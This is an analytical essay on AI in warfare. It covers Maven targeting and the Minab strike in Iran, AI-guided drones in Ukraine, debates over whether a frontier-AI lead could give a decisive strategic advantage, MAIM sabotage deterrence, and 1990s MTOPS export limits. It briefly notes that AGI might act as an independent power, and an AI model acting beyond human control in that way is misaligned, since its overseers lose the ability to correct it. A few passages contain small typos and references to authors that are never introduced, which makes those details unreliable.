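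According to Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's investigators blamed the strike partly on compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had reduced the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People made the outdated record years before the war. The same kind of error is possible without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps and databases. The pace was new, and commanders who want 1,000 targets in a day have a strong reason to skip the checks that would catch an old record. "Reliance on AI" is the vaguest item on the list, because no published account identifies which step of the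 process relied on it too much. Until the Pentagon releases its report, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that speed made the existing problem of outdated records more dangerous.

The armed forces were also slow to learn from the mistake, and went months without sharing what had gone wrong with a target list they could redraw in minutes. The Defense Intelligence Agency ordinarily reviews all the intelligence on such a strike soon afterwards. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered that review by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review.

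### What the speed achieved against Iran

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. There was some basis for this, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said in a 19 March briefing that Iranian ballistic missile attacks on American forces were down 90% since the war began, according to a CNN report carried by KQ2.

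American intelligence assessments from May, however, found that Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its prewar missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*, which summarises a New York Times report. Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil supply passes. Around 90% of its underground missile facilities were at least partly working.

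Both sets of figures could be right. Launchers hidden in tunnels do not fire, so there are fewer attacks, but the launchers survive, and workers can dig out blocked entrances. The bombing seems to have suppressed Iran's missile force much more than it destroyed it. A count of targets struck cannot show the difference, because it includes a tunnel entrance whether or not the tunnel reopens the following month.

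The campaign also depleted American stocks of Tomahawk cruise missiles, Patriot interceptors and other critical munitions, according to the Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Factories replace missiles much more slowly than AI can find targets.

By July Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to sources O'Connor cites. In November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the strait. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victury". *Missing Intelligence*, from the British defence institute RUSI, makes the related point that the campaign's early success depended on intelligence, but intelligence had little influence on the policy the campaign served.

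Without AI, the United States would probably have struck fewer targets in the first days and might have lost more aircraft. Nobody can test this by rerunning the war without the software, as Biddle reran the Battle of 73 Easting. The American technological lead over Iran was about as large as such leads get, but it did not bring a settlement or an open strait.

### Drones and machine vision in Ukraine

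Iran could do little to interfere with Maven. Russia has had years to adapt to what Ukraine and its supporters do, so the war in Ukraine is a better test of how long an advantage lasts.

Maven had its first large success in Ukraine. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, recounts that by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, which it called "points of interest" rather than targets. On some days the corps sent 70, and its record was 267 in a day. American rocket launchers with GPS-guided missiles then made the locations easier to use.

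Russia responded by jamming GPS, which left precise target locations of little help to gunners firing GPS-guided shells. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American shell of this kind, at first hit its target about 70% of the time in Ukraine, but only 6% of the time after six weeks.

Jamming also cuts the radio link to small attack drones, which pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. One answer to jamming is machine vision. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works, and a small onboard computer then tracks the marked shape and steers towards it, so the drone doesn't need the link for the last few hundred metres.

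Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that this kind of guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The average number of drones needed for one hit is one divided by the success rate, so it falls from between six and seven at 15% to 1.3 at 75%. If the figures are right, a cheap guidance module is worth as much to Ukraine as making five times as many drones. The figures warrant some caution, because the people who build and buy the modules have reasons to be optimistic, and smoke, camouflage or a moving target that passes behind trees can break the lock.

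Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. In 2024 Russian units began to fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and commands and cannot be jammed. Ukraine was producing its own in large numbers within about a year. Both sides have since put up nets over roads and sent out interceptor drones to stop drones.

Particular advantages in Ukraine have lasted from a few weeks to perhaps a year, but drones as a whole have become more deadly. An armed force in such a war gains more from replacing its devices quickly than from having one superior device.

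### Adoption in the American and Chinese armed forces

Maven's history gives a fair idea of how long the American armed forces take to adopt AI, even with a large technological lead. The project deployed its first algorithms in Somalia in 2017, within months of being approved. Kraus writes that the special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. The detections were wrong more than half the time. The Army began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, but Maven spread through the forces only after the invasion of Ukraine. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a permanent line in the defence budget.

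Even if American companies lead the world in AI, the American armed forces benefit from that lead only on terms the companies accept, and suppliers' objections have also caused delays. Google left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude or drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, although Claude was then the only language model in Maven. Emil Michael, the under-secretary responsible for research, said he could not simply turn on other models, because connecting one to classified networks takes a lot of work. Other companies have since agreed to supply models. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged in a June court filing that the military had used Grok,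 made by Elon Musk's company, for strikes on Iran.

The Pentagon wants to connect the sensors and commanders of every service, with Maven as a central part. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide this effort and did not track its progress towards specific goals. The services duplicated one another's work, restrictive rules limited data sharing, and few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments. Money is much less of a constraint, as the latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control.

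The evidence on China is thinner and mostly indirect. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 343 People's Liberation Army (PLA) contracts from 2020 for AI-related equipment. They estimated that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8% of all suppliers were under American export controls or sanctions. The contracts show that the PLA was buying widely but not whether its units use what they have bought, and many of the first American algorithms ended up unused.

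Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), also from CSET, reviews dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts on the obstacles to China's military use of AI. The experts worry about collecting and sharing good military data, about networks and sensors, and about how to test AI systems and trust them. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, so some of these problems may have eased since.

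The Chinese list closely resembles the American auditors' list, with complaints on both sides mostly about data, testing and organisation. That fits Horowitz's emphasis on adoption capacity, but it doesn't settle who is ahead. The United States has tried its systems in two wars and learned from some of its failures, and procurement records would not show that advantage. It also publishes its failures more freely than China does, which makes its forces look worse in any comparison based on documents.

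### Goldfarb and Lindsay on prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay anticipated much of this pattern in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), before the war on Iran. They treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction, which they define as using available data to fill in missing information. Identifying a blurred shape as a missile launcher is a prediction in this sense.

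According to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, the argument divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction from those data, a judgment about what to do given one's goals and values, and an action. When one part becomes easier to produce, people use more of it, and the parts that must go with it become more valuable, just as cheaper coffee raises the demand for cups. By this reasoning, easier prediction raises the value of good data and sound judgment.

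Businesses often have plenty of data and a clear aim. An online shop, for example, sees millions of similar purchases and knows that it wants to sell more. In war, data are scarcer, the enemy tries to falsify them, and people on the same side disagree about the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect uncertainty and organisational friction rather than rapid robotic victories. They also expect enemies to attack the data and judgment on which an AI-equipped force depends.

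They divide military tasks into four categories by the quality of the data and how clear the judgment is. Recent cases fit these categories quite well.

| Data | Judgment | What the argument predicts | Recent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Clear | Automation works | Threat warnings to aircrews; a drone homing in on a tank that its pilot has marked |
| Poor | Clear | Automation comes too early and causes targeting errors | The school in Minab, to the extent that commanders relied on AI |
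| Good | Difficult | Software helps people but cannot replace them | Choosing which of thousands of Iranian targets to strike |
| Poor | Difficult | People must decide | Whether bombing would make Iran's government give way |

The argument fits these wars a little too easily, because after a failure a critic can nearly always find some poor data or unsound judgment. It would be seriously weakened if a force with bad data and confused aims won a war because it made predictions faster. That has not happened in Iran or Ukraine, but two wars are a small sample, and Iran had no comparable system for exploiting American mistakes.

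There are also good reasons to think the argument will weaken. AI can improve the data as well as use them. Albergotti suggests that software that routinely compared new satellite images with every entry in the target database might have found the playground in Minab. Language models now propose courses of action and interpret an enemy's intentions, tasks that looked much more like judgment in 2022 than they do today. Errors also matter less to an attacker whose weapons are cheap, because an army that can afford seven drones for each tank doesn't need excellent data about every tank.

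Speed could matter more against an equal opponent. If both sides can find and strike targets within seconds, the side that waits for an officer's approval may lose its launchers first. Some systems are already close to removing that wait. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically until a person approves the target, and that in trials a soldier gave this approval on a phone or tablet. One officer described to Manson agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, expects that "all this stuff will become automated".

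Goldfarb and Lindsay can answer part of this. An officer who approves everything has stopped exercising judgment, and Minab is a reminder of the harm that can follow. Someone must also still decide what the automated force is for. Their argument is strong at the level of purpose, where the war on Iran has gone badly for the United States. It is weakest for single engagements with a clear target and a few seconds to act, which make up a growing part of the fighting in Ukraine.

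In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue against rules that sort AI models by the computing used to train them. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which recommended targets in Gaza, were not large general-purpose models, and they argue that a narrow model built for one military task can do that task better than a general-purpose one. They would restrict data instead, above all the personal data that can help a military identify and locate people. If data are as important as they claim, limits on computing cover only part of what an AI-equipped force needs. They go too far in dismissing any link between computing and capability, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But a threshold set for the most powerful chips would not have affected the computer in a Ukrainian drone or the database entry for a school in Minab, both of which mattered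 a great deal in these wars.

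## Could a lead in frontier AI decide a conflict by itself?

In Iran and Ukraine, AI sped up work that soldiers already did. Some researchers and AI companies expect far more from future frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time). If such models could do the work of AI researchers and weapons engineers, a country that had them a few months early might win a conflict before anyone else caught up. Export controls on AI chips would then protect a much larger military advantage than better targeting.

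In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "decisive strategic advantage" to a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, this requires much more than the power to destroy. North Korea, for example, can threaten to destroy Seoul but dominates nobody outside its borders.

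In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the AI policy researcher Pimpale uses a definition that is easier to test. The leader must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and it must plausibly be willing to do so. Willingness matters because the United States once had something like this advantage and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. For some years after 1945, only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers wanted to attack before that changed. President Eisenhower later rejected such a war because "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". The monopoly also did not prevent the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948.

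### From faster research to a decisive lead

The argument that AI could do what the atomic monopoly did not has four steps:

1. AI models become able to carry out AI research without human help.
2. Research speeds up, so the gap between the leader and its rivals widens.
3. The leader sets its models to work on cyberattacks, industry or new weapons.
4. It uses the results before its rivals can copy them or defend themselves.

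The statistician I. J. Good described the first two steps in 1965. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known recent version, calls them an "intelligence recursion". If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. The result could be superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

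Leaders of AI companies take this possibility seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay on export controls that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make better ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI has written about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote both men and argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

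Official language has moved in the same direction. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" in AI, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rule on rented chips under a headline about "American Super Intelligence Technology". But these phrases don't show that officials expect a few months' lead to settle a war, since dominance in AI could mean selling most of the world's AI.

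### An illustration: a seven-month lead at two speeds

Suppose that two countries follow the same path in AI, one of them seven months behind the other, and that capability doubles at a steady rate. Then:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

A country with a seven-month lead is ahead by a factor of 2 if capability doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 128 (2^7) if it doubles every month. The table shows how the lead would grow from the first factor to the second if each country's doubling time fell from seven months to one when its models reached a capability of 1. All the figures are invented.

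| Month | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.67 | 12 |
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 8 | 128 |

The rival is seven months behind in every row. Its capability relative to the leader's falls from a half to less than a hundredth, even though it makes no mistakes and never slows down.

The calculation leaves out most of what would decide a war. "Capability" has no natural unit, and a model that scores 128 times higher doesn't give its owner 128 times as many missiles. Building factories and testing weapons takes time. Research may also run into diminishing returns or be delayed until chips are available for experiments. If the leader's progress stopped at 128 in month 7, the rival would catch up in month 14. For its lead to be decisive, the leader would therefore have to act while the ratio is high, which is difficult if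 building what it needs takes three years.

Analysts disagree about how fast the doubling becomes. Pimpale expects today's kind of AI to take months or years, rather than hours or weeks, to go from human level to far beyond it. Several projects might then speed up at the same time, with none far ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr expects superhuman ability to arrive gradually and at different times in different fields. In a later article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale counters that AI has improved at about the same rate in many fields. Both could be right, since fields that improve at the same rate from different starting points will reach a given level years apart.

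### Turning better models into power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. Mitre (2025), a vice president of RAND, warned the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" or shift the balance of power more broadly. His other three problems were that AGI might teach amateurs to make dangerous weapons, act as an independent power, or make the world less stable because countries were racing to build it. He also asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of humans.

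Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many weaknesses at once that the victim could not respond. Cyberattack is the quickest route from a better model to an advantage because software needs no factory and AI is already good at hacking. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon accepts that a country that could repair its own weaknesses while disabling an enemy's communications might gain a lot on the battlefield, at least for a while. But the victim can usually restore its systems, so the attacker has to follow up with physical force before that happens.

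A lead in AI that has to be applied through physical force faces all the delays of turning technology into military power. In Fearon's example, AI produces a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, but somebody must still build the factories, and an armed force must still make thousands of decisions about how to use the swarm, many of them contested. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) assessed for RAND how AI could affect competitions such as hiding versus finding. They concluded that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to benefit. Horowitz would expect an old and successful organisation to find such changes difficult.

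Someone who thinks a lead in AI would be decisive can reply that AI would do much of this work too, from designing the production line to writing the training manuals. That is a good reply for paperwork and engineering, but a weaker one for military exercises and budget disputes between the armed services.

Rivals may also shorten the lead by stealing models. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". The Gillis' argument about stolen blueprints doesn't apply here, because a stolen file of a model's parameters is the finished product. A thief can copy a model in hours but still needs hardware to run it, and a country with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies. If most AI researchers are one day software, computing capacity will be the part of a country's lead that is hardest to steal. This is probably the decisive-lead theory's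 best argument for export controls, and it concerns total computing capacity more than the speed of any one chip.

### Nuclear retaliation

Even a country with overwhelming conventional forces can't safely invade one that would answer with nuclear weapons. The defender needs a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. Fearon points to North Korea. Its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and South Korea, yet neither has been able to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. He argues that conflicts between nuclear powers resemble auctions, in which the side willing to accept more nuclear risk wins. That willingness depends on how much a side cares about the issue as well as how strong it is.

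AI would therefore have to defeat their nuclear second strike to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage over Russia or China. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani discussed three ways an attacker might do this: destroy all the weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

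Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect wakes. The defender could use decoys as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing recorded submarine noise. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses even one submarine has failed.

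Missile launchers on trucks are easier targets, and AI is well suited to recognising them in satellite images. But their owners can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive faster, none of which requires advanced technology. In the war on Iran, American forces had AI to help them find targets, yet most of Iran's mobile launchers survived, according to American intelligence. A nuclear attacker would use far more destructive weapons, but it would face a much larger country and could not risk leaving even a few launchers intact.

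An attacker trying to destroy all of a country's launchers would need near-certain success against each one. Suppose the country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each. It could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, so a president would have to trust an AI system's estimate of those odds.

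Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Not everyone agrees that an attack on a nuclear arsenal has to destroy every warhead to be useful. If AI let the United States destroy 90% of an arsenal of 300 warheads, 30 would remain. Most academic theorists see no meaningful improvement in that, because 30 warheads would still devastate the country. American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The dispute is about how much loss a leader would accept, so better technology can't settle it.

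### The cost of defeating a deterrent

Pimpale makes the most detailed case that AI could defeat a deterrent. He argues that attackers have not met the requirements for a disarming strike because meeting them was too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford satellites that watch the whole ocean, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, which he thinks could reduce the deaths from such a strike from millions to tens of thousands and make a leader less reluctant to order it.

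His figures don't quite support the conclusion. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so building more missiles always beats missile defence. He then supposes that the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

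A tenfold cut in costs is a lot to expect. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up about 50–70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the cut would have to come from production. Pimpale expects savings there too, because a satellite's star tracker can cost more than $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand, and much of the difference goes on design and testing. His mechanism is plausible, but for now it gives reason to expect a smaller change than the end of nuclear deterrence.

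Speed matters as much as cost. Winter-Levy argues that a threatened country goes through a period of vulnerability if AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than the country adapts. Thousands of new satellites would give it years of warning, but better software for analysing images that the United States already collects might give it none. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still think that testing, doctrine and political caution would slow the leader down, though they say a very fast takeoff could change their assessment.

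A secure second-strike capability deters only attacks on what its owner would risk nuclear war to defend. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. He also thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. An AI lead could decide a particular war while falling far short of Bostrom's definition.

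### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that feared for its deterrent could also attack the AI project that threatened it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this response. They accept that a decisive lead is possible but conclude that rivals won't let anyone obtain one. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threats range from covert sabotage of a training run to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced chips out of dangerous hands and staying competitive in AI.

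The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with and the United States was still at war with it in November 2026.

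Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a country from continuing its AI project. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that carrying on would require heavy spending on protection, which would slow the project, and would also warn everyone else. Slowing a rival is a more modest and more believable aim than stopping it.

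Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to the most violent threats but hardly applies to hacking. However, hacking may become less effective as AI improves defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the standoff would then depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because governments could deliberately preserve each side's ability to see and sabotage the other's projects. But they would have to leave their most valuable laboratories vulnerable to an enemy, and perhaps to thieves.

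It is also unclear when a country should strike. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, argues that governments can't observe their rivals' progress well enough, and David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that fully autonomous AI research is a clear enough red line. The first reply weakens their own argument, because a recursion that takes years gives rivals time to catch up as well as time to sabotage it, and then the lead may not be decisive. MAIM is most useful if AI progress is fast enough to alarm rivals but slow enough for them to interrupt it.

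Much of the danger depends on what leaders believe, because a leader could start a war over a decisive lead that was never going to exist. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI, the participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

Two recent RAND proposals try to make such a war less tempting. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its infrastructure and keeps up in AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare countermeasures to whatever an adversary's AI produces. Resilience is the more convincing proposal because neither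 government has much reason to trust the other's promises, and because resilience would be useful even if no lead in AI proved decisive. Mazarr writes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

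## How were limits on computer speed set, and why did they have to be replaced?

Governments set speed limits for exported computers long before anyone worried about a lead in frontier AI. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales. They used a list of about ten named machines until 1991, when they replaced it with a speed limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Ordinary products soon exceeded it. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and designers, had already passed it.

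The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. The United States had wanted 2,000 and Japan had objected, but neither had a settled method for choosing a figure. The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a team at Stanford University to develop a method.

### Three premises and two bounds

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, argue that a limit on computers makes sense only if three premises are true:

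- Some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, and nobody can solve them well without one.
- Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
- High-performance computers have features that allow governments to control them.

Limiting computer exports makes sense only if some important military problems require powerful computers, countries of concern could work on those problems, and governments can keep the computers from spreading. The Stanford team thought that all three premises had held during the Cold War. To see whether a limit still made sense in 1995, they looked for a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the performance below which governments can't control computers, and the upper bound is the performance at which important military applications begin. A useful threshold lies between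 them. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, countries of concern can already get computers powerful enough for important military work, and no threshold will help.

The lower bound depends on how hard a machine is to track. Small computers are easier to move than large ones, and a maker can keep track of a dozen machines but not of tens of thousands, especially if it sells them through dealers. The greatest difficulty in 1995 was that customers could expand the machines themselves. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with the full 18. A buyer could start with a version below the limit and add processor boards later without telling the maker. Goodman and colleagues therefore rated such machines at the largest size to which a customer could expand them, which put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

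They also assumed that a new model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, once many people own one and a second-hand market has formed, so they could forecast the lower bound from machines already coming onto the market. They expected it to rise from about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 to 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. A restricted country's own computers could also have raised the lower bound, but the best Russian, Chinese and Indian machines were by then slower than the expandable Western ones.

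The upper bound was harder to find because engineers usually use the best computer their budget allows, which may be more powerful than the job requires. So the team asked them to name the least powerful computer that would do the job, which few of them had ever considered. Lockheed, for example, designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on an IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior computing staff estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough.

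The F-22, the most advanced American fighter and Gilli and Gilli's example of a weapon that is hard to copy, was designed with the help of a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues write that even the old IBM could probably have done the job, but also, somewhat inconsistently, that less capable machines could not have run the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. By 1994, a computer as powerful as the Cray was below the limit. For a country that wanted stealth aircraft, computing was a smaller obstacle than advanced composite materials.

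Most of the roughly 700 Defense Department applications in the team's data needed less computing power than the lower bound, so export controls could no longer protect them. But one group, which included radar image processing and the development of sensors that listen for submarines, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000. A 200-MTOPS workstation could run a global forecast at a resolution of 120 kilometres, but a tactical forecast at 45 kilometres took more than 10,000 MTOPS.

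On these figures, a limit near 4,200 MTOPS would have covered everything that governments could still control, but it would have been out of date within a year or so. A limit of 7,000 would leave very few more applications uncontrolled and would last through 1996. A higher limit would have freed the whole group of applications that began just above 7,000, for little gain in sales. In January 1996 the government adopted 7,000 MTOPS as the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

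The team forecast that this limit would be out of date in 1997, when the lower bound would reach 7,600. They asked for a review at least once a year, but the government left the limit at 7,000 until 1999.

### What the Stanford team could not establish

Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined the decision in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998). They objected that the Stanford team had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The team's estimate of how many machines a maker could track, for example, ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Government agencies also told GAO they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly expanded an exported computer past the limit.

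That last point is weaker than it looks, because an owner can add a processor board privately and leave nothing for an agency to find. GAO's finding about foreign suppliers was better supported. It found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from other countries without restrictions, since Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. So if the machines were uncontrollable, it was mainly because American ones reached restricted buyers through dealers and resale, and nobody had measured how many did.

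The more serious gap was in assessing what the countries of concern could do with fast computers for military purposes. The Stanford team was supposed to do this, but its principal author told GAO that the government didn't collect enough information. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either, because nobody had asked it to. In June 1998, two and a half years after the limits rose, the Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons programmes. It concluded that fast computers would help China's programme most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. For other military uses, the government had set a limit without knowing which countries could make use of the computing power.

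### How MTOPS were calculated

The formal name of the measure was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), and CoCom adopted it in 1990. In simplified form, the calculation went like this:

1. For each processor, find *R*, the most operations it could perform in a second, in millions.
2. Multiply *R* by an allowance for bit length, *L* = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96). An operation on 64-bit numbers counts as 1, a 32-bit operation as 2/3 and a 16-bit operation as 1/2.
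3. Count the fastest processor in full and add the others at a discount. Processors that share a memory count at 75%, and those that exchange data over slower links can count for less.

For processors that share a memory, this gives:

CTP = *R*₁*L*₁ + 0.75 × (*R*₂*L*₂ + … + *R*ₙ*L*ₙ)

Suppose a computer has four such processors, each performing 200 million 64-bit operations per second. Its rating is 200 + 0.75 × 600, or 650 MTOPS. If the processors could handle only 32-bit numbers at the same speed, the rating would be about 433. The discount for additional processors hardly slowed the growth of the rating on real machines. A Cray C90 was rated at 10,625 MTOPS with eight processors and 21,125 with 16, whether or not a given program ran twice as fast on the larger machine.

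The allowance for bit length began to inflate ratings in the late 1990s, when makers of ordinary microprocessors added instructions for sound and video that perform several short operations at once. Four simultaneous 16-bit additions take up the same 64 bits as one long addition, but the formula counts them as 4 × 1/2, or 2, and the long addition as 1. The new instructions could therefore double a chip's rating even though they were nearly useless for simulating an aircraft.

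### The limits from 1992 to 2002

The table gives the limits, in MTOPS, for countries such as China and Russia. From 1996 these countries belonged to "tier 3", the third of four groups that ran from close allies to countries under near-total bans. Most of the limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date of the decision | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
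| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. In February 2000 the limit for civilian buyers rose again, to 20,000 MTOPS, where it stayed for a few months. By 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many people had a machine at home or work that would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

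The 2002 figure came from a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. It didn't stay high by industry standards for long. Intel lists a single later-generation Itanium chip at 160,930 MTOPS.

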